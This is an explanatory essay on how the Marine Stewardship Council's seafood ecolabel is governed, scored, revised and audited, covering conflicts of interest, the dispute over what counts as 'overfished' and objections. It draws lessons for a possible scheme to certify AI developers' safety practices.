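# Ecolabels as a model for certifying AI developers: the Marine Stewardship Council's design and when licensing rewards real compliance

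## What an ecolabel promises and who stands behind it

An ecolabel is a mark signalling that a product does less harm to the environment than similar ones. The leading label for wild-caught fish is the blue one that belongs to the Marine Stewardship Council (MSC), a non-profit organisation based in London. A shopper can judge a fillet's price, colour and taste, but cannot tell from the fillet whether the boat fished from a healthy stock or what else it caught. Customers of AI companies have a similar problem, because a chatbot's answers reveal very little about the precautions its developer took. Several writers have proposed certificates for AI that resemble those used for fish.

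Economists sort goods by when buyers learn their quality. Shoppers can inspect clothes before they pay, but they have to drink a wine to judge it. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck and co-authors, credits Darby and Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973) with adding a third category, credence goods, whose quality buyers cannot judge even after using them. A single fish fillet can have attributes of all three kinds. *Ecolabelling*, an analysis by the Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations (FAO), counts environmental friendliness among the credence attributes, along with nutritional content and food safety. A trustworthy label lets shoppers look for such an attribute before they buy.

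### Why a seller's own claim counts for little

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, analyzed markets in which sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. In his model of the used-car market, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality and a buyer values it at one and a half times that, so every car should change hands. But buyers cannot tell the cars apart, so all cars sell at one price. If that price is 1, only owners of cars of quality 1 or below will sell. The average car on offer then has a quality of 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer, who will not pay 1 for it. Lowering the price does not help, because the owners of the best remaining cars withdraw them. At any price *p*, the average quality is *p*/2 and a buyer values the average car at 3*p*/4, so nobody buys, even though trade could have benefited everyone in the market.

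Real markets are rarely so fragile, but the same mechanism applies to fish. A fleet that leaves part of a stock in the sea to recover gives up income. If shoppers cannot distinguish its catch from that of a fleet that takes everything, both catches sell for the same price and the careful fleet earns less. Printing "sustainably harvested" on the packet does not help, because companies that buy from the other fleet can print it too. The FAO analysis notes that such phrases have no clear meaning and that self-declared environmental claims often fail to narrow the gap between what producers and consumers know. After American canned-tuna companies began calling their product "dolphin-safe", Congress passed a law in 1990 requiring any firm that used the words to be able to verify them.

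Akerlof also listed institutions that keep such markets from collapsing, including guarantees, brand names and the licensing of professions such as medicine. A brand name works because disappointed customers can retaliate by shopping elsewhere. That remedy is weak for a credence attribute, since customers may never learn that the product fell short. Someone therefore has to check the product before the sale, and the choice of checker matters a good deal.

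ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for this field, classifies assessments by the checker's interest in the result. A company carries out a first-party assessment when it assesses its own product or brings in a consultant to do so on its behalf and under its control. In a second-party assessment, the checker has a user's interest in the product, as a supermarket or government purchasing office does when it audits its suppliers. A third-party assessor is independent of the supplier and has no user interest. The FAO analysis uses "second party" differently, for labels that an industry association sets up for its own members, which are a much weaker safeguard than a check by a demanding customer. A large customer may well be stricter than any certifier, but it works for itself, and other buyers may never see what it found.

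### The roles in a licensed scheme

Third-party certification needs only a supplier and an independent assessor, but a licensed scheme divides the work further. The standard owner writes the requirements and owns the label. Certifiers, which the MSC calls conformity assessment bodies, audit applicants and decide whether they pass. An accreditation body checks the certifiers and can suspend them. The licensee is the company that signs a label licence, a contract that sets the terms for using the trademarked label on its products, usually for a fee.

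The ISO/IEC vocabulary does not require this separation. It allows a scheme's owner to be a certifier, a trade association or a public authority. The MSC did not separate all the roles at first either. Gulbrandsen (2009) reports in *The emergence and effectiveness of the Marine Stewardship Council* that the organisation handed the accreditation of certifiers to an outside body only after the FAO issued guidelines for fish labels in 2005. To comply fully, the MSC had to separate writing the standard from approving the firms that apply it. By September 2006 accreditation had passed to the organisation now called Assurance Services International (ASI), which also accredited certifiers for the Forest Stewardship Council, a similar scheme for timber.

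All these organisations play a part in putting the label on hoki, a white-fleshed fish that trawlers catch off New Zealand. The fishery applies to a certifier that ASI has accredited. The certifier appoints specialists in fish stocks, ecosystems and fishery management, who visit the fishery, gather evidence, take comments from outsiders and score the fishery against the MSC's standard. Independent reviewers check their judgement, and a second qualified person at the certifier makes the final decision. The New Zealand hoki fishery first passed 25 years ago and passed again in February 2026. Once the catch is ashore, each company that buys it and sells it on as certified needs its own certificate under a separate standard for chain of custody, the checks that link a labelled product to its certified source at every step. Finally, the brand that packs the fillets signs a licence with the MSC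 and prints the blue label on the box.

In this account, the certifier certifies a fishery but never sees the fish that the shopper buys. The label's accuracy therefore also depends on the paperwork and spot checks that trace the fish in the box back to that fishery. A scheme can fail because an auditor was too lenient with the fishery or because someone substituted a different fish after the catch was landed.

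Separating the roles is meant to keep money from influencing certification decisions. The Marine Stewardship Council's *How we meet best practice* states that the organisation receives no payment for assessments or certifications. The MSC still has a financial interest in growth, because its licence income includes royalties that rise with sales of labelled fish. On the same page, it acknowledges that real or perceived conflicts of interest can arise even in third-party schemes, and gives this as the reason for the outside accreditation body, the peer review and the published audit reports.

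### The founding and size of the Marine Stewardship Council

The Marine Stewardship Council (MSC) grew out of the 1992 collapse of the cod fishery on the Grand Banks, off Newfoundland. According to the MSC's *Our History*, the collapse put 35,000 fishers and plant workers out of work in more than 400 coastal communities. In 1995 conservationists from WWF, the environmental organisation, met representatives of Unilever, the consumer-goods company, to discuss overfishing. Unilever was then the world's largest buyer of frozen fish and wanted healthy stocks to buy from in future. WWF wanted a partner that could persuade supermarkets to join. The two signed a statement of intent in 1996 and launched the MSC in 1997.

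The Marine Stewardship Council's founders had a working model in the Forest Stewardship Council. Gulbrandsen writes that WWF's marine campaigners heard about it informally from colleagues and decided to build an equivalent for fisheries, with a similar name and logo. The founders also had examples of what cheaper methods could achieve. Dolphin-safe and turtle-safe labels each addressed one kind of harm. Wallet cards ranked species for shoppers but did not set requirements for fishing practices or involve inspections. A study for the Monterey Bay Aquarium, which had issued such cards, concluded that distributing more than a million of them had not changed the seafood market or reversed the decline of the fish.

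The founders soon had to give up control of the MSC. Accounts differ on when. The MSC's own history dates its independence to the launch in 1997, Gulbrandsen puts full independence in July 1998, shortly after the founders' seed funding ended, and a WWF interview in the Marine Stewardship Council's *20 years of the MSC* (2018) gives 1999. They disagree less about the reason. Many leaders in the fishing industry saw certification as a risk, and the MSC needed them to apply. A label controlled by WWF would have looked like a campaign against them, and one controlled by Unilever like a big customer inspecting its suppliers. Any label for AI set up by a few leading developers or their critics would probably meet the same suspicion.

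The first Marine Stewardship Council (MSC) certificate went to the Western Australian rock lobster fishery in March 2000. According to the MSC's *Annual Report 2025-26*, 624 fisheries held certificates on 31 March 2026, another 86 were in assessment, and 39 were under suspension. Certified fisheries landed 18.4% of the world's wild marine catch. The MSC's *Our collective impact* reports 51,260 certified sites, including supermarkets, restaurants and fishmongers. During the year, shops and restaurants sold 1.5 million tonnes of labelled seafood, worth more than $16 billion, and the MSC's income was £36.9 million, 93.2% of it from licensing the label.

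Fisheries in the programme caught about 15.5 million tonnes, roughly ten times the weight sold under the label, and certified fisheries landed more than nine-tenths of that catch. Trimming explains some of the gap, since a fillet weighs much less than the fish it came from, but the difference is too large for that to be the only cause. A good deal of certified fish is evidently sold without the label, and the MSC earns no royalty on those sales.

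Wide adoption also does not prove that the sea is better off. Fisheries choose whether to apply, and those in good condition have the least to fear from an audit. Gulbrandsen concluded in 2009 that certification alone was unlikely to halt the decline of fish stocks. The numbers do show that a private body with no legal power can persuade hundreds of fisheries to accept outside audits, and can cover its own costs while doing so.

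### The same problem at an AI developer

For a company that builds AI models, "safety practices" covers several kinds of work. Before release, the company tests whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems, and whether it behaves as intended when acting on its own. The company also adds safeguards, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests and running filters to catch what the training misses. Security staff protect the model's files from theft. When something goes wrong, the company has to investigate, fix the fault and decide whom to tell. Many frontier developers, the companies whose models are at or near the most capable level, also publish a safety framework, a policy that sets out which risks they test for and what they will do if a model crosses a given threshold.

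Customers see almost none of this. They can ask a forbidden question and watch the model refuse, but one refusal is poor evidence of how the model would respond to a skilled attacker's thousandth attempt, and no evidence about the locks on the server room. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021), an early statement of the case for certifying AI, distinguishes "credence attributes", which outsiders can detect as a trend after many observations, from "Potemkin attributes", which they cannot detect without inside information. Its examples of the first are bias and resistance to rare threats, and its examples of the second include a system's security and how extensively its developer tested it. Most of the practices in the previous paragraph are Potemkin attributes. So is the way a crew caught a fish, although a government can at least survey the stock without the crew's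 help. A certifier of AI developers would have to start largely from the developer's own records.

The question is whether the separation of roles behind a fish label could make an AI developer's claims about its safety practices believable. One body would write the requirements, independent firms would audit developers against them, another organisation would oversee the auditors, and a contract would govern who may display the mark.

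Cihon and colleagues argue that certification gives outsiders information that insiders already have, and gives the insiders a motive to improve, because they "get credit for it if they do and get caught if they do not". The evidence they cite comes from older schemes. Studies of ISO 14001, a standard for environmental management, found that certified companies were more likely to have the practices the certificate describes, and that companies with those practices had better environmental records. These are correlations, and may arise because well-run companies are more likely to apply. Some firms also adopted parts of a standard in earnest and other parts for show.

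The paper describes two ways a certificate can fail. In "symbol-substance decoupling", the holder does not meet the criteria, as when a company advertises ethical principles that it never enforces. In "means-ends decoupling", the holder meets every criterion but the harm continues because the criteria are wrong. The FAO analysis gives a possible example of this from the tuna trade. According to anecdotal reports, boats that earned a dolphin-safe label by avoiding dolphins set their nets on juvenile tuna instead. Separating standard-setting, auditing and accreditation mainly protects against the first kind of failure, because even honest auditors and accreditation bodies will certify harmful practices if the standard allows them.

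To keep certification from becoming an empty symbol, Cihon and colleagues recommend that qualified outsiders assess companies repeatedly and collect their own evidence, and that failure seriously damage a company's reputation or business. They also want the burden of assessment to be low enough that good companies still take part, which may be hard to reconcile with auditors gathering all the evidence themselves. Among the seven AI programmes and proposals they reviewed, they singled out a planned Danish label as a moral hazard because a single organisation, funded by certification fees, would set the criteria, review the applications and carry out the audits. The MSC's structure is designed to avoid that hazard.

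In 2021, however, they judged that methods for verifying safety, security and fairness were still being developed, and they found no programme that certified the AI development process itself. They also doubted whether certification could do much for systems that match or exceed human intelligence in many fields, because people might be unable to make the corrections an audit required. They suggested that it might help with such systems only during development, while humans were still in control.

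## How the Marine Stewardship Council writes and revises its standard

### Who decides

A board of at most nine trustees has the final say over the Marine Stewardship Council's standard for fisheries. According to the MSC's *Trustees' Report and Consolidated Accounts for the Year Ended 31st March 2025*, the board elects its own members after advertising each vacancy and interviewing a shortlist. Trustees serve three-year terms, up to a maximum of two. They sit as individuals, so no company, government or conservation group is entitled to a seat. In the MSC's 2026 list of trustees, the chair is a former head of responsible sourcing at the supermarket chain Tesco. The other trustees include a former chief executive of the fishing company American Seafoods, a former Chilean transport minister, and a fisheries scientist who has worked as an auditor for several certifiers.

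Two larger bodies advise the trustees. The Technical Advisory Board has up to 15 scientists and other specialists, who comment on the content of the standard and on methods for applying it. The Stakeholder Advisory Council has up to 17 members. It reserves six seats for fishing and processing companies, six for conservation groups and two for the market sector, and leaves three open to balance the rest. The trustees appoint the members of both bodies, and neither votes on the standard.

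This arrangement stops any single interest from vetoing a change, but it also concentrates power in trustees who choose their own successors. The trustees have to keep the standard strict and the organisation solvent, and a standard that many fisheries failed would leave less fish to label. One trustee also chairs the subsidiary that licenses the label.

The MSC normally carries out a full review of its standard every five years. Under the terms of reference for the latest revision (MSC, 2025), anyone may comment during at least one 60-day public consultation before the trustees give final approval.

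### Three principles and a score out of 100

The standard has three principles. Enough fish must remain in the sea for fishing to continue indefinitely, the fishery must leave other species and their habitats healthy, and its managers must follow the law and adapt when conditions change. These principles are too broad for an auditor to apply directly. Certifiers used to write their own lists of what to check, which "became wildly different in scope and in coverage", as an interviewee named Currey told Sustainable Fisheries UW, a University of Washington website. They now work from a common list of performance indicators. The list had 31 indicators when *The MSC experience* (2013) appeared, and the MSC has since cut it to 25.

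The certifier scores the fishery on each indicator, using an MSC scale on which 60 is the minimum acceptable score, 80 is global best practice and 100 is the state of the art. A fishery passes if it scores at least 60 on every indicator and averages at least 80 under each principle. For any score below 80, the certifier sets a condition, which is an improvement that the fishery must make by a deadline, usually its next full assessment about five years later. If the fishery misses the deadline, the certifier suspends its certificate.

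The indicator for the state of the fish stock shows what the marks mean in practice. It relies on two reference points from fisheries science. Fishing thins out a population, and up to a point the remaining fish grow and breed faster because they have more food. The maximum sustainable yield is the largest catch that a fleet can take year after year. The first reference point, BMSY, is the weight of fish needed to support that catch. Froese and Proelss (2012), in *Evaluation and legal assessment of certified seafood*, put it at about 35–50% of what the sea would hold without fishing. The second, the point of recruitment impairment, is well below BMSY, where so few adults remain that the stock produces fewer young.

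In version 3.0 of the standard (MSC, October 2022), a score of 60 requires at least a 70% probability that the stock is above the point of impairment. A score of 80 requires at least an 80% probability, and the stock must also be at or fluctuating around a level consistent with the maximum sustainable yield (MSY). For 100, the certifier needs 95% confidence that the stock is above the point of impairment and a high degree of certainty that it has recently been around or above the MSY level. Where scientists have no direct estimate, the certifier may use a substitute measure but must justify the choice.

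Suppose a small haddock trawl fishery applies. To keep the arithmetic short, this example uses only four equally weighted indicators under each principle.

| Principle | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Fish stock | Stock status 70, rebuilding plan 80, rules for cutting catches 85, stock assessment 90 | 81.25 |
| Wider environment | Other fish caught 95, protected seabirds 65, seabed 80, ecosystem 90 | 82.5 |
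| Management | Legal framework 95, decision-making 85, enforcement 75, internal review 85 | 85 |

The fishery passes with three conditions, on stock status, seabirds and enforcement. Its stock scores 70 because it is very probably above the point of impairment but has not yet grown back to BMSY. A stock score below 80 also requires the certifier to examine the rebuilding plan, so the table includes an indicator for it.

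The fishery would have failed if its seabird score had been 55, even though its average for the wider environment would still have been exactly 80. It would also have failed if its stock assessment had scored 80 instead of 90, because the average for the fish stock would have dropped to 78.75. Strong scores can offset weak ones only under the same principle, and only if none is below 60, so excellent management cannot offset damage to the seabed.

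Haddock from this fishery would carry the same blue label as fish from one that scored 100 throughout. Conditions let a fishery earn money from the label while it improves, and they let certifiers demand improvements from fisheries that have already passed. The MSC reports that the median score under each principle rises significantly between a fishery's entry and the end of its first certificate. Some of that rise follows from the rules, because certifiers award the scores and a fishery that fails to raise a low one faces suspension. Higher scores also do not necessarily mean that the fish are better off.

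### The trouble with version 3

Version 3.0 came out of a review that began in 2018. It was meant to replace version 2.01, which differed from version 2.0 only in its cross-references, so fisheries had been working to requirements written in 2014.

The new version was stricter. A fishery that targeted sharks had to show that its crews landed them with the fins attached, which prevents crews from cutting off the valuable fins and throwing the rest of the animal back. A fishery that affected endangered, threatened or protected species had to show that they could recover to at least half the level they would have reached without human impact, within three generations or 100 years, whichever was shorter. The same rules applied to every marine mammal, bird, reptile and amphibian, endangered or not. Certifiers also had to quantify unobserved deaths, such as those from stress after an animal has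 struggled with fishing gear.

Another addition, the Evidence Requirements Framework, dealt with the quality of the data used for scoring. Make Stewardship Count (2022), a coalition of conservation groups, welcomed the draft's minimum levels of independent observation, which ranged from 20% to 65% of fishing. It also pointed out that certified fisheries would not fully apply the new standard until close to 2030, and warned that a weaker text would be out of date by then.

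According to the MSC, certifiers and fishery representatives who tried to use the standard complained that it was unclear and hard to audit, and that it could exclude some of the best-performing certified fisheries. The MSC's *Fisheries Program Revisions* reports, in its page on endangered species, that many well-managed fisheries could not meet the recovery threshold because few management bodies use it and there is little data to compare with it. Other parts of the standard were too lenient. Certifiers could dismiss a fishery's effect on a bird or marine mammal species as negligible if the fishery caught fewer than ten a year and the breeding population was large enough, but even a few deaths can matter for species that breed as slowly as whales.

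In January 2024 the trustees approved a plan to repair the standard. The MSC's *Derogation 10* (2024), a temporary exception to the rules, took effect on 1 February and allowed fisheries to keep using version 2.01. For most new applicants, version 3 had been compulsory for nine months. The coalition, by then more than 90 organisations, experts and academics, was "incredibly disappointed", according to SeaChoice's *New MSC standard delayed*.

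In July 2024 the MSC published version 3.1, which clarified the wording. In June it had warned that the deadlines might be postponed again, and they were.

| When the MSC set the dates | New applicants must use the new standard from | Certified fisheries must change over by |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 1 May 2023 | 1 November 2028 |
| February 2024 | 1 February 2026 | 1 November 2030 |
| July 2024 | 1 July 2026, or the end of a review of the evidence rules if later | 1 November 2030 |
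| June 2025 | About October 2027 | Their next reassessment, if their certificate expires after 1 March 2030 |
| 2026 | Early 2028 | As set in June 2025 |

By June 2025 the trustees had decided that clarification was not enough and ordered a wider revision outside the normal five-year cycle. In its terms of reference, the MSC admits that the review behind version 3 had failed to make the standard simpler or usable by more kinds of fishery, two of its five objectives. It also cites widespread inconsistencies in how people interpreted the requirements.

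The resulting proposals loosen some requirements and tighten others. A fishery would have to show that its direct impacts "do not hinder the recovery" of an endangered species. The 50% threshold and the exemption for negligible catches would both disappear. To score 80, a fishery would need a full strategy for managing its effects on endangered species, whereas version 3 accepted a partial one.

High-seas fisheries would score 80 on monitoring if their management policy had an objective of independently observing at least 20% of fishing. Fisheries that use hand-lines or poles would be exempt. The MSC took the 20% figure from a review it had commissioned, which found that international fisheries bodies typically aim for that level. This makes the requirement realistic, but the MSC would be asking for little more than regulators already do. Having an objective is also easier than meeting the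 minimum coverage that the conservation groups had welcomed in 2022.

The revision also corrects a rule that judged fisheries by how they tested their catch rules. International bodies manage tuna and other migratory fish, and their member countries can take years to agree on catch rules. Version 3 gave fisheries for such stocks extra time to meet their conditions, provided they finished with a score of 100 instead of 80. To qualify, they had to test their catch rules with a particular kind of computer simulation. The MSC's *Fisheries Program Revisions* explains that some fisheries for other species used different tests, such as analysing past data, and may have missed certification however well their rules worked. The proposal would let fisheries choose whether to use the extra-time route.

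This time the MSC is testing the text before it publishes. Certifiers apply draft requirements to real fisheries in desk exercises, mock assessments show how whole sections change the scores, and Assurance Services International, which accredits the certifiers, checks whether the wording is auditable. The MSC also considers whether certified fisheries would stay in the programme. It might have avoided years of delay if it had found out earlier how many could not meet the recovery threshold. But the MSC depends on royalties, which gives it a reason to keep fisheries in, and outsiders will find it hard to tell whether it dropped a requirement because nobody could apply it or because too many fisheries would fail.

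The consultation opened on 8 October 2026 and closes on 8 December. The MSC's *Fisheries Program Revisions* schedules a shorter consultation on the final proposals for April 2027, publication of version 4 for September 2027, and its entry into force for early 2028. If those dates hold, a review that began in 2018 will have taken ten years to produce requirements that new applicants must follow. Work on an AI standard with the same timetable would have begun four years before the release of ChatGPT.

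### Healthy stocks and the meaning of "overfished"

Froese, a marine scientist, and Proelss, a lawyer, independently tested the label's central claim. For the 71 stocks that certified fisheries were catching in April 2011, they compared the weight of fish and the fishing pressure with the levels consistent with the maximum sustainable yield. They found too little information to judge 11% of the stocks, and classed 31% of the rest as overfished and still subject to overfishing. "Overfished" meant that fishing had reduced the stock below BMSY, and "overfishing" meant that the fleet was catching too much for the stock to return to that level. To allow for errors in the estimates, they counted a stock only if its weight was more than 10% below BMSY and the fishing pressure was more than 10% above its own reference point.

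The study also looked for signs of recovery in twelve stocks that had suitable data and were below BMSY when their fisheries were certified. Six had since grown, two had hardly changed and four had shrunk by more than 10%. The sample is too small to show what certification does, but it did not support the idea that certification replenishes fish stocks. The study still concluded that buying certified fish was reasonable, because moderately exploited, healthy stocks were three to four times as common in certified seafood as in other seafood.

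A group of MSC staff and advisers replied in *Rebuttal to Froese and Proelss* (Agnew, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2013). They objected that the definition of "overfished" differed from international usage and that some of the estimates of BMSY were unrealistic. Their own analysis of 45 certified stocks found none that was overfished. Froese and Proelss then reviewed the results for the same 45 stocks in *Is a stock overfished if it is depleted by overfishing?* and counted 12 (27%) below BMSY and seven (16%) under excessive fishing pressure. The share of overfished stocks in the same data was therefore either zero or 27%, depending on the definition.

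Suppose a stock would weigh 100,000 tonnes if nobody fished it, and its BMSY is 40,000 tonnes. The FAO and most international fisheries bodies set a lower limit at about half of BMSY, which here is 20,000 tonnes. If the stock weighs 30,000 tonnes, Froese and Proelss call it overfished. Agnew and colleagues call it "depleted" and in need of rebuilding, and reserve "overfished" for stocks below 20,000 tonnes.

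No treaty settles which usage is right. Froese and Proelss base their definition on the law of the sea, which obliges states to maintain or rebuild stocks at a size that can support the maximum sustainable yield (BMSY). One objection is that stocks vary naturally, so even a stock that managers hold around BMSY will often be below it. The 10% margin in their definition allows for only some of that variation.

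However, managers can set the lower limit very low. For North Sea saithe, a relative of cod, they had set it at about a fifth of BMSY. Froese and Proelss point out that, under the MSC's definition, this stock would not count as overfished until fishing had cut it to less than a tenth of its natural size.

The two sides disagreed less about overfishing. Agnew and colleagues accepted the definition and acknowledged that the standard allows overfishing where there is evidence that the management plan will keep the stock at BMSY or return it there by a deadline. Froese and Proelss wanted the MSC to forbid overfishing outright and to mark products from stocks that were still rebuilding. Under the MSC's scoring, shoppers cannot tell such products from the rest.

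*Wild-caught fish populations targeted by MSC-certified fisheries* (Melnychuk, Veneziano and colleagues, 2022) later compared 82 stocks linked to the MSC with 95 that were not. In 2017 and 2018, about 9% of the MSC stocks were below the lower limit, compared with 26–33% of the others. The MSC stocks were also larger on average relative to BMSY.

Nine of the paper's ten authors worked for the MSC, but most of their data came from a public database that the MSC does not run. They also kept suspended and withdrawn fisheries in the MSC group, so its results could not improve just because the worst cases had left. Eight of the MSC stocks were overfished by the end of the period. Scientists had judged all eight to be within sustainable limits when their fisheries joined, but later revised their estimates downwards. Certifiers then suspended the fisheries.

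This is good evidence that labelled fish is less likely to come from a badly depleted stock. It does not show that the label improved any stock, and the study describes only an association. The analysis adjusted for the size of the catch, its price, the region and the type of fish, but well-managed fisheries may be the ones that apply. The study's 9% is not comparable with the 31% that Froese and Proelss reported ten years earlier, because its test used the lower limit, often estimated as half of BMSY.

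The adjustment also shows which fisheries the programme attracts. Stocks with large catches were much more likely to have a certified fishery, while price made little difference. Alaskan stocks were the most likely to have one and South American stocks the least likely. The comparison covers only stocks that scientists have formally assessed, which leaves out many that small coastal fleets depend on. Melnychuk and colleagues wrote partly in response to critics of the label's credibility and relevance, including Le Manach and colleagues (2020), but comparing stock sizes cannot show whether the programme favours large fishing operations over small ones.

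### What an auditor needs from a standard

The argument over "overfished" was possible only because scientists estimate the weight of many stocks and publish the results. Critics could apply a different threshold to those estimates and show how much the answer changed. Others can check an auditor's verdict only if the standard has a measurable outcome and a threshold agreed on in advance.

Several of the MSC's difficulties came from requirements that had either a clear threshold or the data to test it, but not both. The recovery target for endangered species was exact, but few fisheries had the data to compare with it. Version 3 also required fisheries to minimise deaths among such species. Some of those deaths can be counted, but assessors could not agree on how few were few enough. They applied "minimise" inconsistently, so the MSC now proposes to drop the term. The replacement for the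 recovery target requires that a fishery not hinder recovery, and it lets fisheries use a wider range of reference points. More fisheries will be able to produce evidence, but certifiers could more easily reach different verdicts on the same facts.

Friend of the Sea, a competing label, shows that strict wording does not solve the problem. Its criteria excluded stocks with too little data and stocks below BMSY, except where a fishery took only a small share of the catch. Yet Froese and Proelss found no suitable information on 53% of the stocks it had certified, and 19% of the rest were both overfished and subject to overfishing. Friend of the Sea accepted their definitions and withdrew its certificates from three stocks. The MSC rejected their definition of "overfished" but, according to Scientific American's *'Sustainable' Seafood Labels Come Under Fire*, suspended a similar number at around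 the same time.

An AI standard could go wrong in the same two ways. If it told developers to test their models "adequately" before release, certifiers would disagree about how much testing was enough, as MSC certifiers did about minimising deaths. If it set a maximum probability that a model would help someone cause a catastrophe, the threshold would be exact, but an auditor would need a credible way to estimate that probability. The MSC, by contrast, can get its most important measurements from government scientists, who were already counting fish long before the label existed.

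## How fisheries are audited and who pays the auditor

### Hiring a certifier

A fishery that wants the blue label starts by hiring its own auditor. The applicant may be an industry association, a cooperative, a government agency or a partnership between fishers and a conservation group. It chooses a certifier accredited by Assurance Services International (ASI), signs a contract and pays for the audit. The Marine Stewardship Council's *Get Certified*, a 2023 guide for applicants, recommends asking at least two certifiers for quotes and requesting testimonials from their recent clients. The MSC sets few rules for the contract, which stays confidential.

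An initial assessment costs £50,000 to £120,000, according to the guide, which bases this range on anecdotal reports from certified fisheries. Fisheries pay more if they are complex, have poor records or attract many interested outsiders. A full assessment takes 12 to 18 months on average. The certificate then lasts up to five years, during which the certifier carries out four annual audits.

These later audits give certifiers a financial reason to pass an applicant. *A review of formal objections to Marine Stewardship Council fisheries certifications* (Christian, Ainley and colleagues, 2013) reports that annual audits of the large Alaskan salmon fishery used to cost $75,000. A certifier that fails an applicant loses the audit work and probably the reassessment too. Six researchers, three of whom also worked on the 2013 paper, had already called this a potential conflict of interest in Pew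 Charitable Trusts' *Seafood Stewardship in Crisis* (2010). Certifiers can also have other business with their clients. For example, SCS Global Services offers marketing support to fisheries that pass, according to its web page *Marine Stewardship Council (MSC) Certification*.

Certifiers may not act on their incentive to be lenient, because they need ASI's approval to stay in business and could lose other clients after a scandal over one fishery. But the MSC's rules make it fairly easy for a fishery to find a sympathetic firm. Before committing to a full assessment, a fishery can buy a pre-assessment, a preliminary review of where it falls short of the standard. The report is confidential unless the fishery decides otherwise. The guide recommends a pre-assessment partly as a chance "to judge whether a particular certification body is right for you", and the fishery may take the full assessment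 to another firm. Most applicants probably use the review to fix problems, but one that wanted an easy pass could use it to compare certifiers.

The fishery and its certifier next agree on which fish stock, fishing gear and vessels the assessment will cover. The MSC advises applicants to define this broadly so that other boats fishing the same stock can join the certificate later. Until they join, those boats are outside the unit of certification and cannot sell their catch under the label.

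### Where the evidence comes from

Under the MSC's rules, the certifier's team cannot carry out new research or its own stock assessment, so it has to judge the fishery from existing records and interviews. The most important records are usually stock assessments by government scientists or by regional bodies such as the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea. The team also uses logbooks, landing records, satellite tracks of the vessels, scientific papers and inspectors' reports of violations. Onboard observers and video cameras provide evidence about what the crew caught by accident and threw back.

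Some of these sources are more independent of the fishery than others. Its own crews fill in the logbooks, while the scientists who assess the stock usually work for someone else. Observers may sail on only a small share of trips. They covered 5% of fishing on Canada's longline swordfish boats, according to Christian and colleagues, who cite estimates that the fleet caught about 100,000 sharks and 1,200 loggerhead turtles a year alongside its 20,000 swordfish. The certifier had to decide, largely from observations of that 5%, whether the fishery did serious harm to those species.

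When a fishery lacks direct measurements, the team can still assess it using the MSC's Risk-Based Framework, a structured way to estimate the danger to a species or habitat. The MSC warns applicants that poor data may lower their scores and usually makes the assessment more expensive. Because uncertainty counts against applicants, at least in principle, fisheries have a reason to keep good records.

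The certifier's check on forced and child labour is much weaker. Applicants must submit a statement describing how they prevent such labour. The certifier confirms that the statement exists but does not audit its contents, so the label does not mean that an auditor has verified working conditions on the boat. The MSC publishes the statement so that others can examine it.

### From draft scores to a certificate

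The team drafts its first scores from documents and shows them to the fishery, which can supply missing information and decide whether to continue. The certifier announces the assessment and publishes the draft only after this step, so an applicant with poor scores can withdraw before the public learns that it applied. This spares fisheries embarrassment and may encourage more of them to apply. It also makes the pass rate among announced assessments a poor guide to how strict certifiers are.

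After the announcement, outsiders have 60 days to comment, or 30 if the fishery is renewing its certificate. The team then interviews fishers, managers and critics during a site visit, which outsiders can also join remotely. After the visit, it revises the scores. For each condition, the fishery writes an action plan that sets out who will make the improvement and by when. If the plan depends on anyone else, such as a government agency, the certifier needs evidence of that party's commitment before it can issue a certificate.

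Peer reviewers, typically fisheries scientists, examine the draft at the same stage and comment on every score and condition. The MSC's Peer Review College selects them, subject to approval by a committee of outside scientists, so neither the fishery nor the certifier can pick a friendly reviewer. The certifier then publishes a revised draft, and outsiders who took part earlier have 30 days to comment on it. The final draft contains the certifier's decision. If nobody objects within 15 working days, the certifier publishes its last report and issues the certificate.

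Smaller audits follow each year. The certifier may visit the fishery, hold the audit remotely or review new information. It checks progress on conditions and looks for changes that could affect the scores. If important evidence emerges between audits, the certifier can open an extra audit and suspend the certificate. A fishery that has met all its conditions by the third yearly audit may qualify for a shorter reassessment, provided the certifier has dealt with outsiders' valid concerns and the old certificate covers the whole fishery.

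### Who checks the certifiers

ASI accredits certifiers against ISO/IEC 17065, the international standard for organisations that certify products, processes and services. According to the *Benchmark Report MSC* (2024) from the Global Sustainable Seafood Initiative (GSSI), which compares seafood labels against common criteria, ASI checks that certifiers meet this standard, including its requirements on liability and finances. ASI also monitors how certifiers apply the MSC's own rules. When a certifier breaks one, ASI can record a formal finding, demand a correction and impose sanctions. Fisheries and outsiders can also complain to ASI.

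This oversight is better at catching skipped steps than generous scores. An assessor who gives 80 where a stricter colleague would give 75 may have followed every procedure and written a plausible justification. Accreditation also does not remove the payment problem, since ISO/IEC 17065 allows certifiers to charge the organisations they certify.

When two fisheries overlap, for example because they catch the same stock, their certifiers must compare scores and try to agree on the shared parts of the assessment. If they cannot agree, the lower score has applied to both fisheries. The Marine Stewardship Council's *The Fisheries Certification Process Review* proposes to replace this rule with a decision by three independent reviewers appointed by the Peer Review College. Three specialists may well reach a more accurate score, but the old rule has the advantage that a lenient certifier gains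 nothing by refusing to compromise.

### Objections and how rarely they stop a certificate

Outsiders who disagree with a certifier's decision can lodge a formal objection. Christian and colleagues found 19 objections in the MSC's first 15 years, only one of which prevented a certification. Marine Scotland, a government body, lodged that objection over mackerel from the Faroe Islands, which had left international negotiations and set their own catch limits. None of the conservation groups that objected stopped a certification.

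The disputed fisheries were often large. Those certified despite an objection made up 12% of certified fisheries with available data but 35% of the certified catch. A single Bering Sea pollock fishery accounted for about half of that disputed catch.

The success rate was low partly because of the test objectors had to meet. An independent adjudicator, usually a lawyer, decided the case but did not rescore the fishery. The adjudicator could send a decision back to the certifier for a serious procedural irregularity, a material factual mistake or a failure to consider material information. To overturn the scoring judgement, objectors had to show that "no reasonable certification body could have reached such a decision". Even after an adjudicator upheld an objection, the certifier made the final decision.

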